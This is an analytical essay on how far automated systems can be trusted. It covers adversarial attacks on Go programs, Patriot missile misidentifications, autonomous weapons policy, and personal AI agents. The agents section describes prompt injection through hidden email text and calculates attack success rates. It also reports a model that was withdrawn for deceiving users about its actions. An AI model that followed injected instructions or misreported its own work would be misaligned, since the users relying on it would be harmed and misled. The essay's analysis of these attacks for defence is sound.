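Evidence normally brings people with different priors closer to agreement, but a record of games without incident barely does so. Suppose a weakness, if there is one, would show itself in ordinary use about once in ten million games. Even with the weakness, there is a 90% chance that a million games would pass without an incident. Such a record lowers one assessor's probability that the weakness exists from 10% to 9.1%, and a more suspicious assessor's from 90% to 89.1%. The two would still make opposite decisions,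 and each could defend theirs equally well. Someone acting alone can accept that, but a licensing authority that has to justify its decision to others can't simply pick one of the two estimates.

Attacks on other programs of the same type are better evidence about q than the system's own record. In Go, people have tried cyclic attacks on KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, FineArt, Golaxy and the vision transformer, and all seven have lost to them. With a uniform prior, seven losses out of seven give a mean probability of 8/9, or 89%, that the next program will also be vulnerable. The seven were trained in much the same way, so the figure is reasonable for an eighth Go program of the same type but a poor guide to anything else. Failed attacks may also go unpublished, which would make the figure too high. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

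For a complex system, q in the literal sense is probably close to 1. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every Go program must have weaknesses, and Tseng and colleagues note that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them. If q is 1, the user in the example can rely on the system only if attackers exploit the weakness in fewer than 0.4% of uses. That rate is no easier to estimate than q, and it will change over time. It depends on whether anyone finds the weakness and on how much they could gain from it, which increases as more people rely on the system.

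So the Bayesian reply shows that an assessor can always make a decision, and sometimes an informed one, but it doesn't make the resulting trust well supported.

### A range in place of a number

Imprecise probability theory describes the assessor's knowledge more modestly, by allowing a set of probabilities when the evidence doesn't single one out. If the assessor can say only that q lies between 10% and 90%, the expected failure rate is between 0.2% and 1%. The tolerable rate of 0.5% lies inside that range, so some of the assessor's probabilities favour relying on the system, others favour refusing, and the range justifies neither choice.

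Theorists disagree about what to do next. A permissive rule allows either choice if at least one probability in the set supports it. A cautious rule is to choose the option with the better worst case, which here means refusing the system unless the alternative is worse still. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method applied earlier to driverless cars, follows the cautious rule.

A critic could say that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number. Widening the range to be safe makes things worse, because an assessor who lets q be anything from 0 to 1 can never learn. Bayes' rule doesn't move a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

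A narrower range does respond to the right kind of evidence, which is a serious search for weaknesses. Suppose a search would find an existing weakness four times out of five, and it finds nothing. The range for q drops from 10–90% to about 2–64%, and the expected failure rate now lies between 0.12% and 0.74%, which still straddles 0.5%. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, q lies between 0.4% and 26%, and the failure rate between 0.10% and 0.36%. Relying on the system is now the better choice for every probability in the range. The main advantage of using a range is that an assessor can see when the evidence isn't yet good enough and roughly how much more is needed.

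The calculation assumes that a search finds an existing weakness four times out of five and that separate searches are independent. Testers can estimate the first figure by trying their method on systems with known weaknesses. The method of Wang and colleagues would do well in such a trial, because it eventually beat every defended Go program that Tseng and colleagues tested it against. If it failed against a 2026 network after a comparable effort, that would be real evidence against a weakness. The second assumption is doubtful because most of the attackers in these experiments ended up with some form of the cyclic attack, so two failed searches by the same method may provide little more evidence than one.

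### What an attack costs

If weaknesses almost certainly exist, it makes more sense to ask how much computing it takes to find one. Tseng and colleagues define a Go program's robustness as the least computing anyone would need to train an opponent that beats it in a given share of games, using no more computing per move than the program does. A tester can begin to measure this, and the defences plainly affected it. The absolute amount, which is what an attacker has to supply, rose from 2,223 GPU-days for the original attacker to 3,671 for the one that beat KataGo's May 2024 network, and the newer attacker won less often. As a share of the computing used to train KataGo, it fell slightly, from 10% to 9%, but only because KataGo's own training had nearly doubled.

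Knowing what an attack costs lets a regulator compare it with what an attacker would gain. If an hour on one of these chips cost a dollar, the original attack would have cost about $53,000, which is a lot to spend on winning board games but very little compared with what a bank robber could steal. The regulator could require that a system withstand attacks by an independent team with at least a plausible attacker's budget and the same access. A developer can also reduce the gain, for instance by capping what a single use can do, as Utah's 90-day supply limit does.

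The measure has a serious limit, which Tseng and colleagues acknowledge. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the resources needed, since nobody can try every method and rule out an attack that needs fewer. Two upper bounds are known in advance. Someone who repeats a program's whole training should end up with an equally strong program that wins half the games, and someone who steals a copy gets the same result without any training. A defender wants a lower bound, but failed searches for easier attacks only suggest one.

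The first attack costs the most to develop. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network started from an earlier one, and the extra training took only 293 GPU-days, or about $7,000 at the same assumed price. Pelrine needed no training computation once he had game records to study. The cost of discovering a weakness therefore matters while the weakness is secret, but after that an attacker needs to cover only the cost of copying the attack, which may be close to zero. The defender then depends on repairing the system faster than the attack spreads.

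Attacks also keep getting cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every year, a $53,000 attack would cost about $1,700 after five years, even with no improvement in method. Methods are improving too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a way to find situations that defeat game-playing programs without training an attacker, and contrasts it with the expensive search used against KataGo. AI models that look for weaknesses on their own could lower the cost further. An attack cost measured in 2024 may therefore be far too high by 2026, so any licence that relies on one should have an expiry date.

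Mathematical proof could in principle supply the missing guarantee of a minimum level of performance. For image classifiers, researchers have developed certified defences, which guarantee that no change to an input below a certain size will alter the output. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these certificates guarantee less than users think. They show that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would be certified on every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. Many certificates don't cover changes such as rotating the picture. Go has no obvious counterpart to a small change in an image, because the cyclic attack consists entirely of legal moves, and a proof would have to cover every game an opponent could play.

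## The Patriot missile and autonomous weapons: not knowing who is who

A Go player knows who the opponent is, but the crew of an air-defence battery has to work out which objects on its radar are enemies, and a computer does most of that work. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot, a system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British and an American aircraft, killing all three people aboard. The computer had classified one aircraft as an incoming missile, and in the other case it had reported a missile that didn't exist. Patriot also stopped at least eight of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it fired at during the war, so its record against missiles didn't reveal the danger to aircraft.

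### Two aircraft

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army advised against using automatic mode when it introduced the system in 1984. It changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an interception.

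On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards an airbase in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification request, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

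The software classified the Tornado by comparing its flight path and other features with those of anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. This made the criteria so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the crew knew little about what else was in the air.

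The classification already depended on the lack of a reply to the encrypted request, since a reply would have prevented it. If the crew took the silence as confirmation of the classification, they were counting the same evidence twice.

After this incident, some units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the target's expected position, found no missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 in the area.

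### What the crews had learned

The British inquiry found that crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of the system's human side, says they had less than ten seconds.

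Other people in the Army had better information. Hawley reviewed two decades of test reports and found that Patriot had misclassified targets in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the findings never reached crew training. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

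The crews therefore had good reason to trust the system, given what their instructors had told them, but it was less trustworthy than they believed. Their role also made errors hard to catch. A general who asked for Hawley's help described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that nobody can stay vigilant for long when almost nothing goes wrong, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He had warned the Army about this in 1992, after anecdotal reports of close calls in the Gulf War. But he concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing.

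### What a classification is worth

Even a crew that knew Patriot's error rates exactly would have needed another number to decide how far to trust a classification. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a classifier recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 2,000 for a missile. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a target labelled "missile" really is one are

(missiles ÷ friendly flights) × (0.99 ÷ 0.0005).

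The second factor is 1,980 and belongs to the classifier. The first is the base rate, which depends on who is in the sky:

| Friendly flights per missile | Chance that a target labelled "missile" is one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% |
| 10 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 66% |
| 4,556 | 30% |

The last row matches the war in Iraq, where the Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. The Board thought that trusting the software would be necessary under heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, and the table shows why both can be true.

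Patriot seems to have done better than this invented classifier, since nine of the 11 engagements by American units were against real missiles. But all nine were ballistic missiles. The only target labeled as an anti-radiation missile was a friendly aircraft, the Tornado. The base rate of real anti-radiation missiles was presumably even lower than the one in the last row.

One error in 2,000 flights would also be a demanding standard for each battery. The Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries in the region, Patriot had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million observations could produce several mistakes.

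Whether to fire also depends on the stakes. If there is a 30% chance that the target is a missile, a crew should not fire when wrongly destroying an aircraft does as much harm as a correct shot prevents. But if a correct shot prevents three times as much harm as a wrong one does, firing is justified, because the reliance rule then allows errors in up to 75% of shots. A crew that expects to die can therefore reasonably fire at a target that is probably friendly, at least if it can't wait for more information.

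### When nobody knows the mix

Testers can measure the factor of 1,980 by flying missiles and friendly aircraft past the radar on a range, but they can't measure the ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft in a future war. If they test with equal numbers of each, 99.95% of the "missile" labels will be correct. That percentage will be lower in a war where friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles.

If the crew knows only that there are between ten and 10,000 friendly flights per missile, the chance that a target labelled as a missile really is one could be anywhere from 99.5% down to 17%. As with the unknown weakness in a Go program, this range can include the threshold for acting, and more tests of the classifier will not narrow it much.

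The labels provide some information about the mix. In the illustration, 41,000 friendly flights would produce about 20 false labels, and nine missiles would bring the total to about 29. An analyst who saw 29 labels could subtract the expected 20, but the number of false labels could easily be nine higher or lower, so the analyst could narrow the number of missiles only to between zero and 18. Even this estimate would take a month of data, and the Tornado was lost early in the war.

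The mix also varies with place and time. A missile symbol deserves less trust under the approach to a friendly airfield than over empty desert. The problem is usually worse on the ground, where there are no flight plans to help identify civilians and fighters may not wear uniforms.

### Knowing what and knowing why

In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish the trust soldiers place in equipment from the trust they place in one another. Thin trust requires only that something behave predictably and reliably in familiar conditions. A soldier who trusts a rifle needs to know what it will do. Thick trust rests on knowing why someone acts, so it extends to unfamiliar conditions, in which soldiers regularly rely on one another. A soldier who knows what a comrade cares about and how she weighs risks can roughly predict what she will do in an ambush they never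 practised. In Lee and See's terms, thin trust rests on performance and thick trust on process and purpose.

Roff and Danks apply this to weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, respond to changes in context and make plans beyond their immediate goal. Such a weapon may do something new even in familiar conditions, which undermines thin trust. Soldiers are unlikely to know why it acts as it does, and human ideas of belief and desire may not apply to it, which undermines thick trust. They conclude that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

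Armies may need to combine three proposed remedies. A specialist could work with an autonomous weapon as a handler works with a military dog. Whole units could train with it, from boot camp onwards or on low-stakes missions. Armies could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

Patriot's history suggests how hard this would be. Handlers need years to learn a complex system, but Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, reports that the Army's personnel rules kept moving Patriot operators on before they became competent. Joint training helps only if it includes surprises. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school showed that crews could train this way with good results, but the Army did little to adopt the method. Hawley also complains that serious evaluation during acquisition usually comes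 when a design is nearly finished, with little time or money left to change it. In a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems of 2003, crews again shot at friendly aircraft far too often.

The remedies would also probably not create thick trust. A handler who has watched a weapon for years has mainly a long, detailed record of its behaviour. That record can make the handler's trust much more specific, but the trust is still thin, and a software update could make part of the record obsolete.

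### Does more autonomy mean less trust?

If Roff and Danks mean that people trust a weapon less as it becomes more autonomous, they are wrong about Patriot, whose crews trusted it more as the Army automated more of its work. Their claim is more convincing if it means that greater autonomy reduces how much trust soldiers could justify.

A system's results can be predictable even when its actions aren't. Anyone can predict that KataGo will beat a person who plays normally, even though nobody can foresee its moves. The result is predictable because winning is clearly defined and every game follows the same rules, which is rarely true in war. Trust also depends on which decisions a weapon makes for itself. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in Increment, Danks prefers to speak of autonomous capabilities rather than autonomous systems. A drone that steers itself around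 trees isn't necessarily harder to trust if a person still picks the target.

Autonomy undermines justified trust most when it exposes a weapon to more kinds of situations than testers can cover. Suppose testers can run 6,000 trials. A weapon confined to a strip of sea for an hour might meet 20 kinds of situations, so each can be tested 300 times. If there are no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate in any given kind of situation is below about 1%. A weapon that plans its own route for a day might meet 2,000 kinds, so each can be tested only three times. Even with no failures, the upper bound would then be 63%.

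### Changing what the weapon sees

An opponent can make a weapon fail without breaking into it. In the Increment interview, Danks says that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make many driverless cars' vision systems read it as a speed limit sign. The attacker changes only the car's surroundings, which Danks says people in the field call "passive hacking". Like the cyclic attack on Go programs, passive hacking uses inputs chosen to cause failure, but an attacker can use far more kinds of input on a battlefield than on a Go board.

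Suppose that, in the illustration, an enemy makes friendly aircraft look like missiles, so that the classifier mislabels one in 20 instead of one in 2,000. The factor of 1,980 falls to about 20. With the mix of aircraft and missiles seen in Iraq, fewer than 1% of targets labelled "missile" would then be missiles. False targets can also appear when no enemy is trying to create them, as happened with the interference that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

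Deception can also work by making an army distrust its own weapon. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. An enemy who could deliberately provoke such mistakes might disable an air defence without destroying any of it.

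Danks expects that every complex weapon can be tricked, so the practical question is whether the trick takes more resources than it is worth to the enemy. Attacks on a Go program can be measured the same way, but a state at war can commit far more resources. He also warns that an enemy would try to use any off switch. He would rather have a person examine the weapon and its surroundings and decide whether to launch it. This works best for short missions, because some weapons can circle for hours waiting for a target, and the scene the person approved may have changed completely by the time the weapon strikes.

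### Limits on weapons, and on people

The main reply to Roff and Danks is that armies don't need to understand why a weapon acts as it does if they test it realistically and limit when, where and against what it can act. The 6,000 trials show how much such limits can help. Limits can also control the mix of aircraft and missiles the weapon encounters. If commanders keep all aircraft out of an area, anything falling into it on a ballistic path is very probably a missile, however often the weapon misidentifies aircraft.

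But limits work only if everyone observes them. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return, but the planners who wrote the procedure had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Putting the launchers on standby was another limit, and a misunderstood order removed it.

Defenders of autonomy add that people are unreliable too. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the shooting down of Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. People fired the missiles at all three airliners. These cases are a good reason not to treat human approval as a guarantee, but they don't show that a machine would have done better.

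A person and a machine may also do better together if the person has information the machine lacks. Suppose an operator rejects 90% of the illustrative classifier's false labels but also 5% of its correct ones. With the mix seen in Iraq, the operator would save about 18 aircraft and let through half a missile on average. In an attack with 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, the same operator would save almost no aircraft and let through about five missiles. An operator who has only the computer's information and always agrees with it would not change the outcome in either case.

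So the right amount of human control depends on the mix as well. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators, and warns that too little trust is dangerous in such attacks. After 2003 the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which stops Patriot from firing without an operator's consent. Someone still has to notice when conditions call for a different setting, and people who monitor automation are bad at noticing rare changes.

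### American rules in 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator. It must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

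The Pentagon's original directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already listed spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. The directive therefore calls for the right kinds of evidence, but Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive some of the senior reviews and that key terms remain ambiguous. Waivers are most tempting in an emergency, when conditions are also most likely to differ from those of the tests.

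The 2023 version of the policy was still the latest in March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. Such reports might have revealed Patriot's earlier test failures.

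The pressure to move faster is also strong. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). CSIS argues that the United States should experiment with autonomy now, in its own exercises, because Russia is already learning from combat in Ukraine. This is close to the joint training that Roff and Danks want, and it would expose many faults with little harm. But organisers choose who takes part in an exercise, so it can't show what mix of friends, enemies and civilians a weapon will meet in a war.

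Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, came into dispute in February 2026 over the model's use in fully autonomous weapons. A model's general test scores cannot show whether it is reliable enough for that use, because they don't measure its errors in identifying targets or the mix of people it would encounter.

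NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Officials could apply this to a supplier that refuses to allow a particular use because it doubts its own product. A supplier may have other motives for refusing, but it may also know of test failures that the military has not seen. If the supplier could lose the contract for speaking up, soldiers are less likely to hear about those failures before they rely on the weapon.

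## Personal AI agents: dealing with strangers

The Patriot crews misidentified aircraft because they knew too little about who was in the air. A personal AI agent, which reads mail, browses the web and buys things for its user, has a similar problem because almost anyone can send it text. The user can count how often the agent books the right table or answers a message sensibly. But most of that record comes from dealings with honest people, so it is a poor guide to what a dishonest person could make the agent do.

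### What the agents do

OpenAI launched its Dots agents on 29 September 2026. The Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes agents that work around the clock on their own cloud computers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

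Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free, and Meta plans to earn money by taking a cut of transactions. Users therefore have a reason to check Muse's purchases more carefully than its calendar entries, because Meta would profit from a purchase even if the user didn't need it.

*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's account of trying a Dot soon after the launch. In his account, the agent declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, replied to a bookkeeper's questions and looked up the lease to complete a form for an insurance broker. To be this useful, an agent has to respond to people other than its owner and open the owner's files to do so. The bookkeeper was presumably entitled to the answers, but an impostor who wasn't could have sent exactly the same questions.

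Users may also misjudge an agent's record if they rely on its own reports. The day before the launch, OpenAI said it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI (2026) confirms in that model's system card, and the company describes GPT-6 Astra as much better aligned. Users who track an agent's record should still compare some of its reports with their sent-mail folder and bank statement.

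### Text that gives orders

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of words, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish commands from other text. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by putting instructions into text the model will read, hoping it will follow them as if they came from the user. An email about a parcel might contain, in white letters on a white background, an order to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the agent may also forward the statement.

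Relying on an agent therefore means relying on everyone whose text it reads, or on its ability to resist them. Human assistants also pay forged invoices, and Dykstra (2026) grants in *Accountable partial understanding* that delegating to people isn't safe either. But he points out that companies recognise the manipulation of employees as an attack and train people to resist it. Anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer it, which takes less effort than manipulating an employee and is less familiar. People also tend to admit when they are unsure, whereas AI systems sound almost equally confident whether or not they have good grounds.

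Every copy of an agent shares its weaknesses. Suppose an injection works 5% of the time. An attacker who sends it once to each of a million users will succeed with about 50,000 of them. An attacker who targets a single user can keep trying, and if the attempts are independent, 14 of them give a 51% chance of success and 45 give 90%. Resisting 95% of attacks in a test therefore offers little protection against someone who can send email for free.

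OpenAI's tests suggest that prompt injections are hardest to stop where personal agents are most exposed, in the tools and outside content they use. In December 2025 its testers found a new class of injections against Atlas, its browser agent. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company updated the agent but warned that such attacks were unlikely to disappear soon. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections typed directly into the chat rarely worked on a later model, but that those arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. GPT-6 Astra is newer and may do better. But an attacker who finds an injection that works can repeat it with much less effort than it took to find, as with attacks on Go programs.

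### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, helped by one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) describes an attack that began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team tried to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September they offered another engineer a job at a fake company and gave him a coding test that contained malware.

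According to Binance's report, as described in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems on 20 October. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets, and they then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

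Accounts differ on how much the tool mattered. Constantin's article opens by saying the tool gave the hackers control of the wallets, but its timeline shows only that the tool helped them reach two developers' systems. Landymore's headline blames "vibe coding", or letting an AI write the code. But the engineer was only looking for a coding tool, and a malicious advertisement could have caught someone looking for any other software.

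Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the tool was the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he described the rest as a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. He said, "None of it required a model." Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial reason to stress fake interviews, but his reading fits the timeline best.

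So we know the tool played a part in one step. Neither Constantin's timeline nor Segal's account shows whether the attackers injected instructions into it or gave it orders from the engineer's computer, or whether they could have reached the two developers without it. The Binance case is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection, but better evidence that companies underestimate L, the loss if a system fails. A company will estimate a much smaller L if it considers what an internal tool might get wrong rather than what an intruder could do with the tool's access.

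### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Agents also have to choose whom to deal with. Suppose a user's agent is trying to buy a used camera from a seller it has never dealt with. Many systems would give the seller a single trust score, which can hide how little information the agent has. Steve Marsh's early computational model of trust, built in the 1990s, uses scores from −1 to just below +1. In *And so, to Calculations*, he admits that a score of zero could mean that the agent has no information, that it is ambivalent, or almost anything else.

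Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, uses three numbers instead. From r good experiences and s bad ones, an agent calculates

belief = r/(r + s + 2),

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The three always add up to 1. If a single number is needed for a decision, expected trust is belief plus half the uncertainty, which comes to (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This is the probability of success that an assessor with a uniform prior would reach, so the expected trust adds nothing to the Bayesian mean. The advantage is that the uncertainty stays visible:

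| Good experiences | Bad experiences | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 49 | 49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

A complete stranger and a seller who cheats half the time both get an expected trust of 0.5, but one good trial purchase would raise the stranger's to 0.67 and the cheat's only to 0.505. The agent should therefore test the stranger with a cheap purchase but not waste money testing the cheat.

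The method also handles secondhand reports. Suppose the agent has never dealt with the seller, but another agent reports eight good experiences. If the agent's belief in this source is 0.5, the reported belief of 0.8 is multiplied by 0.5 to give 0.4. Disbelief stays at zero, because praise from an unreliable source is no evidence that the seller is bad, and the remaining 0.6 becomes uncertainty. Expected trust is 0.4 plus half the uncertainty, or 0.7, compared with 0.9 if the agent had had those experiences itself.

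An agent would have a belief of 0.4 with no disbelief after one and a third good experiences of its own, since 1.33/3.33 is 0.4. The eight reported experiences therefore count for less than two of its own. If the report passes through a second source of the same quality, belief drops to 0.2 and expected trust to 0.6, so the agent learns almost nothing from a long chain of hearsay.

An agent should base its belief in a source on how good the source's past recommendations were, not on unrelated behavior such as how well it pays its bills. To show that trust depends on the task, Marsh gives the example of his brother, whom he trusts but would not want as his pilot.

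### How reputations fail

These calculations assume that the agent knows whose record it is looking at, that real customers wrote it, and that the seller will keep behaving the same way. Often none of this is certain on an open network.

A seller with a bad record can discard its name and come back under a new one. Since a stranger starts with an expected trust of 0.5, this raises the seller's score as soon as buyers have had more bad experiences with it than good. Buyers will then rarely meet a seller with a very bad score, however many sellers are dishonest. The system can discourage this by counting less than half of the uncertainty about a newcomer as trust. If it counts a tenth, a stranger starts at 0.1, and a seller with eight good and eight bad experiences on record would lower its score by starting again. But honest newcomers also start at 0.1, and many may never find a first customer.

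A seller can also create fake reviewers. Suppose 100 of them each report eight good experiences, and the buyer's agent has a belief of 0.5 in each reviewer. Each report then counts as one and a third good experiences, so together they count as about 133 and raise expected trust above 0.99. The agent could instead give unknown reviewers a belief of zero, as the formula implies for a source with no record. Fake reviewers would then have no effect, but neither would honest reviewers the agent doesn't know, who may provide most of the available information.

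The hardest case is a seller who behaves well in order to cheat once. Suppose a seller completes 98 honest sales of $10 each, which gives it an expected trust of 0.99, and then offers a camera for $5,000. If the camera is worth $5,200 to the buyer, the possible gain is $200 and the possible loss is $5,000. The reliance rule therefore permits a failure rate of up to 3.8%, and the agent buys. But the small sales are poor evidence about the large one, because a seller planning to steal the $5,000 would also be honest until then. After the theft, the seller's expected trust is still 0.98, because the formula gives a $5,000 fraud no more weight than a $10 success.

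The seller would lose more trust under Marsh's model, because Marsh suggests lowering trust much faster after a bad experience than raising it after a good one. That protects the next buyer but doesn't help the one who has just lost $5,000. Limiting what the seller can gain from cheating is better protection. The agent might refuse any purchase many times larger than those in the seller's record, or have a third party hold the money until the camera arrives.

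### Signed identities

Many of these tricks depend on anonymous names that are easy to create, so one remedy is to give agents identities that others can check. An agent can sign its messages with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that a message was signed with the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. A bank or government can issue a certificate that ties the key to a person or company.

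If certificates are hard to get, a seller can't easily return under a new name or invent 100 customers. But if each certificate costs $20, 100 fake customers would cost only $2,000, and a $5,000 fraud would still be profitable. The price matters less if each person can get only one certificate, but enforcing that limit depends on how carefully the issuer checks.

Certificates also identify someone to hold responsible. Dykstra notes that a colleague who approves a change can be questioned and punished, but when an agent approves it, nobody is responsible unless people have designed the system to make someone responsible. A seller has more to lose from a single betrayal if it knows a court could trace it, at least if it is within the court's jurisdiction.

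But a signature shows only which key was used to sign a message. Suppose Newton's Dot's belief that the bookkeeper makes only proper requests is 0.9. Without a signature, its belief that a message really comes from her is 0.5, so its belief that the request is proper is 0.45. A signature might raise the 0.5 to 0.99 and the 0.45 to 0.89. No signature could raise the belief that the request is proper above 0.9, because the remaining doubt is about the bookkeeper.

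If the bookkeeper has her own agent and it has read a poisoned document, it can pass on the attacker's request with a valid signature. Stolen keys also produce valid signatures, and the Binance thieves relied on stolen credentials for the last step. Much of what a personal agent reads, such as reviews and web pages, comes from people who will never sign anything. An agent that read only signed text would be safer but of little use for comparing internet providers. Signed identities are therefore useful for payments and for requests between agents, where someone has a reason to sign, but they are a poor defence against prompt injection.

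### How agents check each other

How readily agents trust each other matters more as they deal with each other more often. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this by making it costly for agents to check on their partners. Lee and See would call what she measured reliance, because it is behaviour, but she compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. This separates the effect of a partner's record from the model's general caution.

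In her game, four agents are locked in a room and can escape only if one of them volunteers the right four-part password. Each agent knows the solution to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part of the password. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a random agent dies. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

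Copies of one model played three of the agents. The fourth was a script, which Chen could make right or wrong in any game without telling the others. The table gives the average number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
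| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
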